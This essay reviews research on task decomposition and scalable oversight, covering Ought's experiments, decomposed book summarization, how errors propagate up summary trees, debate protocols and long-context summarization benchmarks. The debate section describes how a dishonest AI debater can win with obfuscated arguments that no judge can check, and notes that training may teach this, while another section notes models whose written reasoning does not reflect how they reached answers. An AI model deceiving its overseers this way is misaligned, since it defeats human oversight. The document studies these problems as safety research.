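In 2022, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller (stuhlmueller on the Effective Altruism Forum) came closest to explaining why the team stopped its early experiments. While explaining why Ought now built a product, he said that choosing a suitable task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it. He wrote that the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". This explains why the team lost confidence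 in such experiments, but he did not say that it was why they stopped.

Critics of factored cognition think the results were predictable. People who divide a hard problem at work spend much of their time explaining it to each other, and Relay's players did the same. Some tasks may not split well.

Defenders answer that a few dozen people with short time limits could not have tested the idea. After a hundred rounds of iterated amplification in which each worker asks two subquestions, the final model would stand in for a tree of roughly 2^100 workers. Those workers would be copies of one model and could all learn the same way of dividing and reporting work, while Ought's participants were often strangers who had to invent a way of doing so. One defender had predicted before the first relay that ten minutes would be far too short for a hard problem. Stuhlmüller had written that larger experiments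 would be necessary while Ought's were still small.

This is a fair defence of the idea against Relay, but it also means that Ought's experiments provide little support for the idea. The critics can also reasonably reply that human organizations usually get harder to coordinate as they grow, so anyone who expects the opposite at enormous sizes needs a reason.

The argument experiment is harder to dismiss because adding workers might not have fixed its errors. All the judges of a step saw the same incomplete evidence, so most of them could miss the same gap.

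Ought's rule for combining judgments would also have caused problems in larger trees. A depth-2 argument had about four steps. If judges pass a sound step 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they would accept a true claim 81% of the time. A depth-5 argument in which each claim rests on three others has 121 steps, and the judges would accept a true claim only about once in 500 attempts. To accept true claims 90% of the time, they would have to pass about 99.9% of sound steps. Deeper trees therefore need much more reliable judges or a more forgiving rule. Exploring only one disputed path, as Ought did in 2019, keeps the number of steps small, but the result then depends on the honest expert choosing the right path.

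### Language models as the workers

In 2019, Ought tried to automate decomposition with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. Ought's system split trivia questions into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It got about 30% of the trivia questions right. On estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time.

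EleutherAI, an open research group, ran a more controlled test with GPT-3. It gave the model ten worked examples, then an arithmetic problem with nested brackets, such as (2 + (5 - 1) * 8) * 9. GPT-3 had to answer immediately in one condition and write out each intermediate step in the other. EleutherAI also tested functions that call other functions. It used one prompt to have GPT-3 identify the values it needed and another to have it combine them, so the number of subtasks grew exponentially with depth.

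| Depth | Brackets, answer at once | Brackets, step by step | Functions, answer at once | Functions, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Longer answers also give a model more computation, which might have explained the improvement. EleutherAI tested this by padding the direct questions with blank space to the same length. GPT-3 did slightly worse, so the improvement came from the written intermediate results.

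In the most impressive column, however, GPT-3 wrote all the steps for the bracket problems in a single text with the original problem in view, much as a person would with pen and paper, so the column does not test workers with little context. Only the function problems divided the work between separate prompts, and there accuracy fell to almost nothing by depth 3. The prompt may be partly responsible, since its worked examples contain wrong numbers. One gives f(5) as 5 and then uses 44.

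The gain also disappeared on harder material. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems where guessing scores 20%, GPT-3 scored 20.8% with examples that showed only answers and 22.5% with examples that showed reasoning. EleutherAI suspected that splitting the problems into steps didn't help because each step still required too large a leap for the model, such as working out which quantities to multiply.

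Ought put its own work with language models into Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. In *AMA Ought*, a public question session in August 2022, the team explained that the hard part of forecasting was often the research and reasoning behind a forecast, so it had decided to focus on those. By then, Elicit searched for academic papers and answered questions about them.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described how Ought developed parts of it. A developer starts with a program that splits a task into very few steps, each done by a language model. For example, to find what placebo a medical trial used, one step might pick the most relevant section of the paper and the next might read the answer from it. The developer runs the program on papers with known answers, finds the step that went wrong, and improves it or splits it further.

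Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to help developers find the faulty step. It records every call the program makes and displays the calls as a tree. Developers can open any call to see the exact prompt and the model's response.

Reppert and colleagues tried this on three tasks and tested it against simpler programs on papers set aside for that purpose. Accuracy rose from 25% with the simpler programs to 65% in describing placebos, from 53% to 70% in judging whether trial participants had followed the treatment, and from 38% to 69% in answering questions about papers on language processing.

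These gains are large, but Reppert and colleagues write that their decompositions helped mainly by letting the model make better use of long texts. The developer also always had the correct answers, so the experiments did not test whether decomposition helps someone who cannot judge the final result. The researchers' larger aim was process supervision, in which people check the steps of a model's work instead of only its outcome. They expected training on outcomes to eventually "crush" process supervision on performance unless tools improved.

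Checking a model's reasoning steps is useful only if they show how it reached its answer. A model may ignore the reasoning it has written, or favour an answer for a reason it never mentions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes this less likely. They compared ordinary chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing and then answers, with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in the same text. In the other, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context.

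Answering subquestions in separate contexts produced the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Keeping the subquestions in one text fell in between on both measures. This supports the safety argument for separating contexts but suggests that doing so reduces accuracy, although the researchers tested only one model on four question-answering tasks. A plausible reason is that a worker who cannot see the whole question can neither bend her answer to suit it nor use it to resolve an ambiguity.

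In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) used decomposition to check finished summaries. Their program splits a summary into separate claims, and a model estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The program multiplies these probabilities to score the whole summary, so ten claims at 95% each give a score of about 60%. For simplicity, George and Stuhlmüller assumed that errors in different claims are independent.

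They tested it on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which half the summaries contain a subtle false statement. With ChatGPT as the checker, accuracy rose from 61.2% with chain of thought to 71.2% with separate checks. When ChatGPT listed and checked all the claims in one prompt, accuracy was 63.3%, so most of the gain came from separating the checks. With the stronger GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 75.5% with chain of thought to 76.2% with separate checks. The stronger model gained much less from separate checks on this benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

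Checking summaries one sentence at a time helped GPT-4 correct its own work. George and Stuhlmüller had models summarize eight abstracts in answer to a research question. The number of detected errors fell by 45% when GPT-4 checked each sentence separately before revising, but rose by more than a third when it checked the whole summary at once. The experiment used the same kind of check to criticize the summaries and to count their errors, which may exaggerate the improvement.

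George and Stuhlmüller also checked about a hundred claims by hand. They agreed with GPT-4 every time it labeled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it labeled one unsupported. They would probably have missed many of the errors GPT-4 found, such as a slight exaggeration of a paper's findings, without its criticism. Contractors without specialist knowledge, whom they had earlier asked to do such checks, agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims. An abstract takes only a minute or two to read, so the difficulty was the expertise required.

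### What became of Elicit

In September 2023, Elicit became a separate company. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of Ought's staff moved there (Ought, 2023). Ought's board expected the non-profit to do very little for the next few years. Elicit announced $9 million in funding and said that more than 200,000 researchers used its product each month.

The clearest public example of decomposition in Elicit comes from the year before. In *AMA Ought*, the team explained how a system might answer the question "Was this a double-blind study?" The system would keep splitting the question until a model had to decide only whether one paragraph of the paper mentioned a placebo. That model might return its confidence and the most relevant phrases. The team used this example to illustrate its goal and did not say that Elicit already worked this way throughout.

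Elicit's funding announcement describes a product that finds papers, extracts information from them and organizes it into concepts. Extracting the same details from many papers divides naturally into small tasks, but the company does not appear to have disclosed how much decomposition it still uses, or whether newer models read each paper in one pass.

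## How errors and lost context travel up the tree

Ought's workers and OpenAI's book summarizer could not see the rest of a task while working on one piece of it. In the book project, this could make the final summary wrong or incomplete even when every summary beneath it reasonably described the text it covered.

### Three ways to get a book wrong

A detail can look minor where it occurs and turn out to matter later. Suppose a gardener in a mystery novel remarks in chapter 2 that he never learned to drive, and in chapter 30 this clears him of the murder. Nothing in the page and a half around the remark shows that it matters, so a model summarizing only that passage can easily leave it out. If so, the model that combines the summaries higher up the tree gets the solution without the clue, because the summary of chapter 2 was finished before the ending was read. OpenAI gave the model its earlier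 summaries along with later passages, but that doesn't help if those summaries lack the remark.

A model can also write something false because it lacks the context to interpret a passage. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". This error may be more likely to reach the final summary than the correct detail would have been, because a marriage proposal is harder to leave out of a summary than a dance.

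Information can be lost even when every step is done correctly. Love or resentment may build up through small details in many chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary. The chapter summaries rightly omit these details, so the final summary lacks one of the book's main themes. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to split a book, instead of following a fixed rule, might avoid some failures, but that this one might remain.

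The first complaint on the labelers' list was that the model confused characters. It often credited actions to the wrong person, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or the author. Wu and colleagues suspected that joining summaries made this worse. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, perhaps because the book takes it for granted and few single passages state it.

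### How the losses add up

A rough calculation shows how quickly details disappear. An average book went through four levels of summary. If an important detail independently has probability q of surviving each level, it reaches the final summary with probability q⁴, which is 0.66 when q is 0.9 and 0.41 when q is 0.8.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a detail that stands out in a leaf summary will probably stand out higher up as well. Suppose half the details always survive and the other half survive each step 80% of the time. The average survival rate at the first step is still 90%, but 70% of the details reach the top instead of 66%. Books also repeat details. If three passages mention a death and each passage's leaf summary has an 80% chance of including it, all three summaries will omit it less than 1% of the time.

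The same arithmetic applies to errors. An average book takes about 224 calls to the model, one for each task in its tree. If each call has a 1% chance of introducing an error, again independently, the chance that the whole tree is free of errors is 0.99²²⁴, or about 11%. Raising that to 90% would require the model to make no more than about one error in 2,100 calls.

An error in the tree doesn't always reach the final summary, because later steps discard most of what the leaves contain, including mistakes. Errors probably also cluster, since a model that has confused two sisters in one chapter will tend to keep confusing them. More than 11% of trees would then be free of errors, but the others would contain more of them. Both calculations use invented rates for illustration.

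Splitting a task helps only when the task is hard enough, because each extra step is another chance to fail. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) looked for the difficulty at which splitting starts to help, using Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. One task was to take a certain letter from each word in a list and join the letters. They compared splitting the list with having the same model reason through the whole list several times and choose its most consistent answer, using a similar amount of computation.

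When the prompts contained worked examples only from other kinds of task, splitting the list improved results only once it reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words. When the model got a subproblem wrong, the error often carried over into the answer above it. With a stronger model, splitting would presumably start to help only on longer lists, but this experiment used just one model.

### Why local grading hides the errors

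OpenAI's labelers judged each summary against the text the model had just summarized. At height 1, the labeler has a dozen leaf summaries, one of which mentions the marriage proposal, and two attempts to condense them. The attempt that includes the proposal looks accurate to her and covers an important event, so it better fits her instructions. An attempt that leaves the proposal out, perhaps because it fits badly with the rest of the chapter, looks worse. Her choice trains the reward model to prefer summaries that pass the error on.

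At this level, the labeler can't penalize a summary for leaving out the gardener's remark or the slow build-up of resentment, because neither is in the text she reads. Every task in a tree can therefore get a good rating while the book summary gets a poor one. This fits the lower ratings that people who had read the books gave to whole-book summaries.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in which each task would be to summarize the whole passage of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. A labeler judging a summary of ten chapters could save time by relying on the model's chapter summaries, and read the chapters themselves when the summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The reward model for the final task would then predict how well a summary reflects the book, which is what the developers care about, rather than just how well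 the model did the last step. Wu and colleagues did not build this, citing the short context window, more complicated software, and somewhat harder work for the labelers.

Even this design depends on the labeler noticing that something is wrong. She has a reason to open the book when summaries contradict each other, but not when a false proposal appears in an otherwise smooth summary. She could also check a few statements at random, which would catch some such errors and give the developers an idea of how common they are, though she would still miss omissions.

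*ReadingMachine* (2026), a method for reading and synthesizing large collections of text, searches for "orphans", which are claims from the sources that the summaries don't represent, and puts them back. The number of orphans stayed high on every pass and tended to rise. The count is partly inflated because the check is deliberately strict and may flag a claim that a summary has absorbed into a more general statement. Each pass also rewrites the summaries from scratch, so claims restored on one pass can drop out on the next. The search starts from a list of claims, which may leave out a theme that no single passage states.

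### What better splitting recovers

The model drops the gardener's remark because its input doesn't show what will matter later. Including a question gives it a basis for choosing what to keep. If the question is whether the gardener could have driven the getaway car, his remark is worth keeping. This is presumably why, in a small trial by Wu and colleagues, passing a question down the tree made 29 of 100 questions answerable, compared with 10 using the ordinary summaries.

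The advantage is somewhat smaller, 37 against 22, if the count includes partly correct answers and ones that a reader could infer. Both totals may be low because many of the questions did not seem to be about the book supplied. The approach also requires a question in advance, which people who ask for a summary usually don't have.

Another remedy is to use later tasks to revisit what earlier ones covered. Wu and colleagues' general procedure allows this because it creates subtasks one at a time, but their book summarizer followed a fixed plan. A model that chooses its own subtasks, as some now do, can respond to the revelation in chapter 30 by searching the earlier chapters for anything about the gardener and cars. It has to search the original text, since the summaries no longer contain the answer.

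Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested dependent subtasks on a much simpler problem, replacing each word in a list with its length and then reversing the list. The model labels each subproblem so that later ones can refer to it, as in "Reverse the list: {P-1}". The program inserts the earlier answer once it is ready. Splitting the problem began to outperform solving it whole at a list length between five and seven words.

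The merging instructions also allowed the model to fix any mistakes it found in the partial answers. It had a fair chance of finding them because each subproblem came with its own data. If the answer to "What is the length of the word 'Abdou'?" is given as 6, the model can count the letters again. A model that merges chapter summaries can't check them this way because it doesn't have the chapters.

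Supplying source passages gives it something to check against. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Litu Ou and Mirella Lapata cut novels and court documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had Meta's Llama 3.1 models summarize each one. In the most successful version, a separate program also picked out key sentences from the chunk, about as long in total as the summary. When the model merged chunks, it received either the summaries and the sentences together or the sentences alone. Ou and Lapata then checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand:

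| What the larger model received when merging | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Summaries and source sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

These percentages come from very few claims. The first two rows match 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22. But automatic scores for 194 novels show a similar pattern. On a measure that compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, the larger model scored 42.2 with summaries only, 45.6 with both, and 23.5 with source sentences only.

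Source sentences work badly on their own because they take up so much room. A few lines of dialogue may cover one event that a summary could cover in a clause, leaving less space for other events. Yet methods that used only source text scored best on two automatic measures that compare a summary with the source, even though their summaries often dwelt on casual conversation and scenery. Like OpenAI's labelers, these measures can check whether the text supports a statement but are poor at detecting that something more important is missing.

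*SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that assigns a separate AI agent to each document in a collection, adopts the idea of bringing source text into the merging step. The source text should help most with misreadings. If the sentences from the ball include the dancing, the model may correct the false proposal. Source text helps less with clues, because the program selects sentences from one chunk at a time and has no more basis than the summarizer for picking the gardener's remark.

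### Whether hard problems split at all

These repairs work only if someone can tell which question to ask or which passage to keep. Critics of decomposition argue that, for hard problems, making that choice is a large part of the work and requires understanding the whole problem. An engineer may find that the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, or that a problem with a chip goes away once she understands what the customer needs. Someone given only the laser problem would keep working on the laser. A team of ten can handle this by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

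The critics also point to business, where they expect a product designer who can code to build a better product than a designer and an engineer would together, and a business owner who knows contract law to get a better contract than one who relies on a lawyer. Companies have had strong incentives to close this gap and haven't found a general way to do it. The critics accept that some work splits well, as assembly lines show. But recursive decomposition needs nearly every piece of a task to split, and a single piece that doesn't can spoil the result.

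A related argument is that good questions come from the answers to earlier ones. Suppose each answer increases a worker's understanding by a fraction c, so that after t questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. With c at 0.1, ten questions multiply it by 2.6, and a hundred multiply it by nearly 14,000. The formula is crude, but it shows how much a worker can lose when a time limit reduces the number of questions she can ask in sequence. However many helpers she has, a worker with an hour can't go through as many rounds of asking and answering as someone who spends months on the problem. She could ask the helpers what to ask next, but finding the right question may be about as hard as solving the problem.

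Defenders reply that organizations divide work all the time and achieve things that no individual could. Critics answer that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person, so these achievements don't show that people can succeed when each does only a small piece.

Defenders also expect copies of one model to avoid office politics, and economists do trace much of organizations' inefficiency to conflicting interests. But avoiding politics would not solve the problem of lost context. A player in Ought's relay experiment, commenting on *solving math problems by relay*, compared the relay to returning to one's own work after a break without the right notes. If people have this trouble with their own earlier work, copies of one model may have it too.

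A better argument is that developers can teach an elaborate way of dividing and reporting work just once, and all the copies can share it. One critic accepts this but thinks that proposals should then make it more central and that researchers should test it on people now.

Better models also reduce how far a task has to be split, because the tree only has to reach pieces that a model can do in one go. A model that can consider the laser, the algorithm and the customer's needs together doesn't have to separate them. This answers much of the objection about producing the work, but it leaves a person with larger undivided pieces to judge.

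When a person is judging an answer, though, a model that already has one can do the splitting for her by setting out its argument as a series of claims to check. One step in a university-level proof might be that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this without understanding the rest of the proof.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate, a method of scalable oversight, relies on this kind of checking. Two AI models defend different answers to a question, and each tries to point a human judge to a false claim in the other's argument. They break the disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide one directly. If the method works, the judge can reject a very long argument after reading a small part of it.

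*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials, many of them on physics questions, in which people acted as the debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient. Their improved rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

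They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater defending a false answer picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. She argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If she makes ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. Both debaters know that the argument almost certainly contains a flaw, but neither knows where.

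The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number has factors, so at least one of the two claims must be false. To say which, she would need to know where the factors lie, and if she could do that for every X, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make a less obvious argument of this kind about every physics question they had been studying.

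Checking individual steps rarely exposes an obfuscated argument, because nearly all of its steps are correct. If one step in a thousand is false, 20 random checks will find it only 2% of the time. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long either, because honest ones may also be long. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each, even though less than half of each argument was written out. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim.

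Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They thought arguments that meet neither condition could also limit iterated amplification. Such arguments are a worse problem than the accidental errors in a book summary, because training a debater to win could teach it to produce them.

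*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, builds robustness into the rules of debate. One model, the prover, splits a claim into parts. A second model, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, and the prover must challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw in a claim. If neither model can find it, the estimator can give many parts low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

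However, the estimator can also defeat a sound argument if a small change in the probabilities would overturn its conclusion. An honest prover wins only if it can find a less fragile way to split the claim. Three of the researchers later found an error in the original proof and corrected it by changing the definition of a stable argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how much robustness matters. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If a dishonest debater says that 66 of them do, at least 17 of those must be false examples, so one random check has about a one in four chance of finding one. If she says that only 50 do, there may be just one false example, and a random check has a 2% chance of finding it. Under the paper's proposed rules, the opponent can object that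 the second argument is too fragile and win on that ground alone.

The papers may need arguments of their own, so the process repeats at each level. With a one in four chance per level, an opponent has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the lie in a four-level argument on each attempt, and needs about 770 attempts to find it with 95% probability. That is still far fewer than the roughly 96 million smallest claims in a four-level tree with 99 branches at each split. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions and receive answers. However, if a conclusion needs all 99 parts to be true, finding a single false part takes on the order of 99 checks.

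These results are proofs and do not test how real judges behave. They assume that people judge the smallest questions correctly and that everyone agrees on how the parts bear on the whole. The protocols also do not establish true conclusions supported only by fragile arguments, and it is an open question how many important conclusions are like that.

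## Reading the whole text at once: what long context replaced and what it still gets wrong

Wu and colleagues left out the last step of iterated amplification, in which the trained model answers in one go, without a tree of subtasks. For books, this would have meant training a single model to summarize a whole book directly, for example by imitating the summaries at the top of the tree. They did not try this because the model would have needed a very large context window. They also expected it to save little computing power, since most of the computation in a tree happens at the leaves, where the model reads the book itself.

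Within a few years, developers had enlarged the context windows of general-purpose models enough that a user could paste in a novel and ask for a summary. This has an advantage over training a model to imitate the tree's summaries, the step that Wu and colleagues described. Such a model would probably have learned the tree's errors too, such as mistaking a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. A model with the whole chapter in its window can avoid that error.

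### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Early in their project, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried giving the model the original text that came before each passage of a book. The model did worse than with summaries of that text, because its context window held too little of the original to be useful.

OpenAI's next models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had context windows of 4,096 and about 8,000 tokens, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The average book in OpenAI's project was roughly 120,000 tokens, still 15 times the size of GPT-4's window. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization* reports that in 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 had a window of 200,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of a million. Google later doubled Gemini 1.5 Pro's window to two million.

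Since then, the number of models with the largest windows has grown more than the windows themselves. Anthropic's support page *How large is the Claude API's context window*, from earlier in 2026, lists 1 million tokens for only three models and 200,000 or more (about 500 pages) for the others. In the newer table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, even the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has a 1-million-token window. The *Graphwalks BFS >128k* page on the leaderboard LLM Stats lists 1.1 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro novels of up to 488,101 tokens.

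Reading a book this way is also cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the model can read an average book for about a dollar. Text that the system has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens, so each further question about the same book adds two or three cents, plus the cost of the answer.

### The length a model accepts and the length it can use

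A model's stated window size is the amount of text it accepts, but how well it uses a text of that length depends largely on its training. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often train a model first on stretches of about 4,096 tokens, roughly a chapter of a novel, and adapt it to longer texts afterwards. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all since superseded, and found that their answers became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

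For years, developers tested their models' context windows by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking the model to find it. Models became very good at this, but they can pass the test by matching words. The Decoder describes a benchmark called NoLiMa, on which models often missed an answer that was worded differently from the question.

GraphWalks is harder. The model receives a long list of connections between points and has to name the points reachable from a given start in a certain number of steps. If it overlooks an early connection, it may also miss every point beyond that connection. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it found, and a perfect score is 100.

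According to Agentpedia, a website about AI coding tools, Anthropic published results for two of its models in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell further, from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier version of the test, which requires finding only the points that lead directly to a given point, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It could find individual facts almost anywhere in its window, but lost accuracy when it had to combine many of them. GPT-5.5, whose window is over eight times as long as 128,000 tokens, scored only 45.4 on inputs above that length, according to LLM Stats. Newer versions have replaced all three models.

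An average novel is only half the shorter of Anthropic's two test lengths, so the drop at a million tokens matters more for archives and long series than for one book. Missing a passage also does less harm in a novel than missing part of a graph, because novels repeat what matters. But summarizing a novel requires the model to work out what to look for, which is already specified in a graph problem.

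Hamilton and colleagues tested seven models from early 2025 on 40 novels, ten in each of four length groups. Given a whole novel, each model wrote one sentence per chapter, gave the last known location of every character, and estimated how much time passes in the story. Each model also did the same tasks one chapter at a time, and the researchers joined the results. A model scored well if its answers about the whole novel resembled its own joined answers.

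They concluded that no model kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, but some models' summary scores held steady. GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on the shortest novels and 0.82 on those above 128,000 tokens. Llama 4 Scout, which had the largest context window in the test, at 10 million tokens, was also steady. DeepSeek V3 fell from 0.75 to 0.30, not far above the 0.24 that unrelated summaries scored. Keeping track of characters was much harder. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.17 on the shortest novels to 0.09 on the longest, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.10 to 0.02.

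The comparison favours splitting. The chapter-by-chapter answers are much like the leaves of OpenAI's tree, and a model that sees only one chapter can misread it for lack of context. If the same model reads the whole novel and gets that chapter right, its score goes down because the two answers differ. The low scores for locations therefore show that the models' answers changed with the length of the text, but not which answer was wrong. This bias can't explain DeepSeek V3's collapse, because a better reading of a novel would still resemble a list of its chapters' events.

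### Merging, updating and reading in one pass

Before context windows could hold a whole book, models summarized books in two main ways. Hierarchical merging builds the same kind of tree as OpenAI's book project, but without the special training. In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single running summary, shortening it whenever it gets too long. Updating was supposed to avoid the main weakness of merging by giving the model a summary of everything before each chunk.

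In practice, updating produced more confusing summaries than merging. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 newly published books by both methods, in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Four proofreaders marked each passage that confused them and wrote a question about it. For example, one summary stated that "a mysterious man" introduces the main character to something called Arrivalism, and the proofreader asked who the man was. The proofreaders marked 840 such errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

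Part of this gap comes from length, since the updated summaries had more sentences. But the rates that Chang and colleagues give for each type of error add up to about 22 errors per 100 sentences with updating and 13 with merging. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so an updated summary went through more than 40 rounds of revision. Each round could cut the sentence that introduced a character while leaving later mentions of him. The updated summaries did contain more detail, and some readers preferred them for it.

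The proofreaders had not read the books. They could notice when a character appeared without introduction, but not when a well-written sentence was false. The study therefore measured only how well the summaries read.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, measured accuracy. They avoided the cost of having people read books for the purpose by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, and then buying those books. Five models summarized 26 books by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each claim against the book they knew:

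| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72.1% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78.2% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.7% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. All five models are long out of date, but the table is still informative about chunk size. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could read most of them whole, and it was clearly the most accurate. Its larger chunks may not be the reason, because GPT-4 Turbo's chunks were almost fifty times as large as GPT-4's and its summaries were no more faithful. Claude 3 Opus may have been the better model. Chang and colleagues had found something similar for coherence. Larger chunks did not improve merged summaries,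 though they did help Claude 2 with updating.

About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. This never happens in the book, but no single passage is enough to show that. Readers also complained that every model's summaries left out events and themes, and found that even Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo gave too much space to the end of a book and too little to the beginning.

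*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by using the same model, GPT-4o, for every method. GPT-4o summarized five sets of news stories and scientific papers in a single prompt, by merging, and by updating. The single prompt gave the most faithful summaries on all five sets. Updating often left out the middle documents entirely, because the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to rewrite it around the newest document.

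These inputs averaged between about 800 and 7,600 words, which GPT-4o could easily read at once. The experiment therefore shows what is lost by splitting texts unnecessarily, but it didn't test texts near the limit of what a model can use. The experiment also relied on an automatic checker that agreed with human judgements only 63% of the time on a balanced measure where guessing scores 50%. Such a checker can reveal a consistent difference between methods but not its exact size.

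So the evidence favours reading in one pass for texts well within a model's usable length, but it is weaker for whole novels. A clean test would give one current model the same new books by each method and have people who know the books check the results. It should also include merging with source passages, which Ou and Lapata used to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Summaries that lean towards the ending

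Newer models still favour endings when they summarize novels. Hicke and colleagues collected 150 out-of-copyright novels and their Wikipedia plot summaries. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarized each novel twice from the full text and twice from just the title and author. The researchers then matched each sentence of every summary to the chapters it described.

The researchers did the matching by decomposition. They gave the model GPT-OSS the summary and one chapter at a time, because giving it a whole novel might have caused the failures they wanted to study. GPT-OSS scored an F1 of 80 on four novels that two experts had matched by hand, so some of its matches are wrong.

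On a scale where 0 is the start of a novel and 1 is the end, the average sentence in the Wikipedia summaries described a point at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for summaries by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is only about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, the average for this collection, but much of it comes from the models' summaries concentrating on the very last part of the book. The human summaries covered the book fairly evenly.

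The lean appeared when the models were given the full text. Across all nine models, summaries written from the title alone had an average position of 0.53, about the same as the human ones, while summaries written from the full text averaged 0.57. Larger models leaned more. One possible cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier part of the text affects the next word. Hicke and colleagues examined it in a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on four novels. With *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, about 90% of the summary sentences described the chapter that received the most attention. With *Rookwood*, which has 51, less than a third did. We can't conclude from four books and one small model that the same thing happens in GPT 5.4.

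In other respects, reading the book clearly helped. About 23% of the sentences in summaries written from the title alone matched no chapter, often because the model had invented something, compared with 5 to 7% in summaries written from the full text. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%, compared with 22% for Wikipedia's editors. The successors to both models may lean less.

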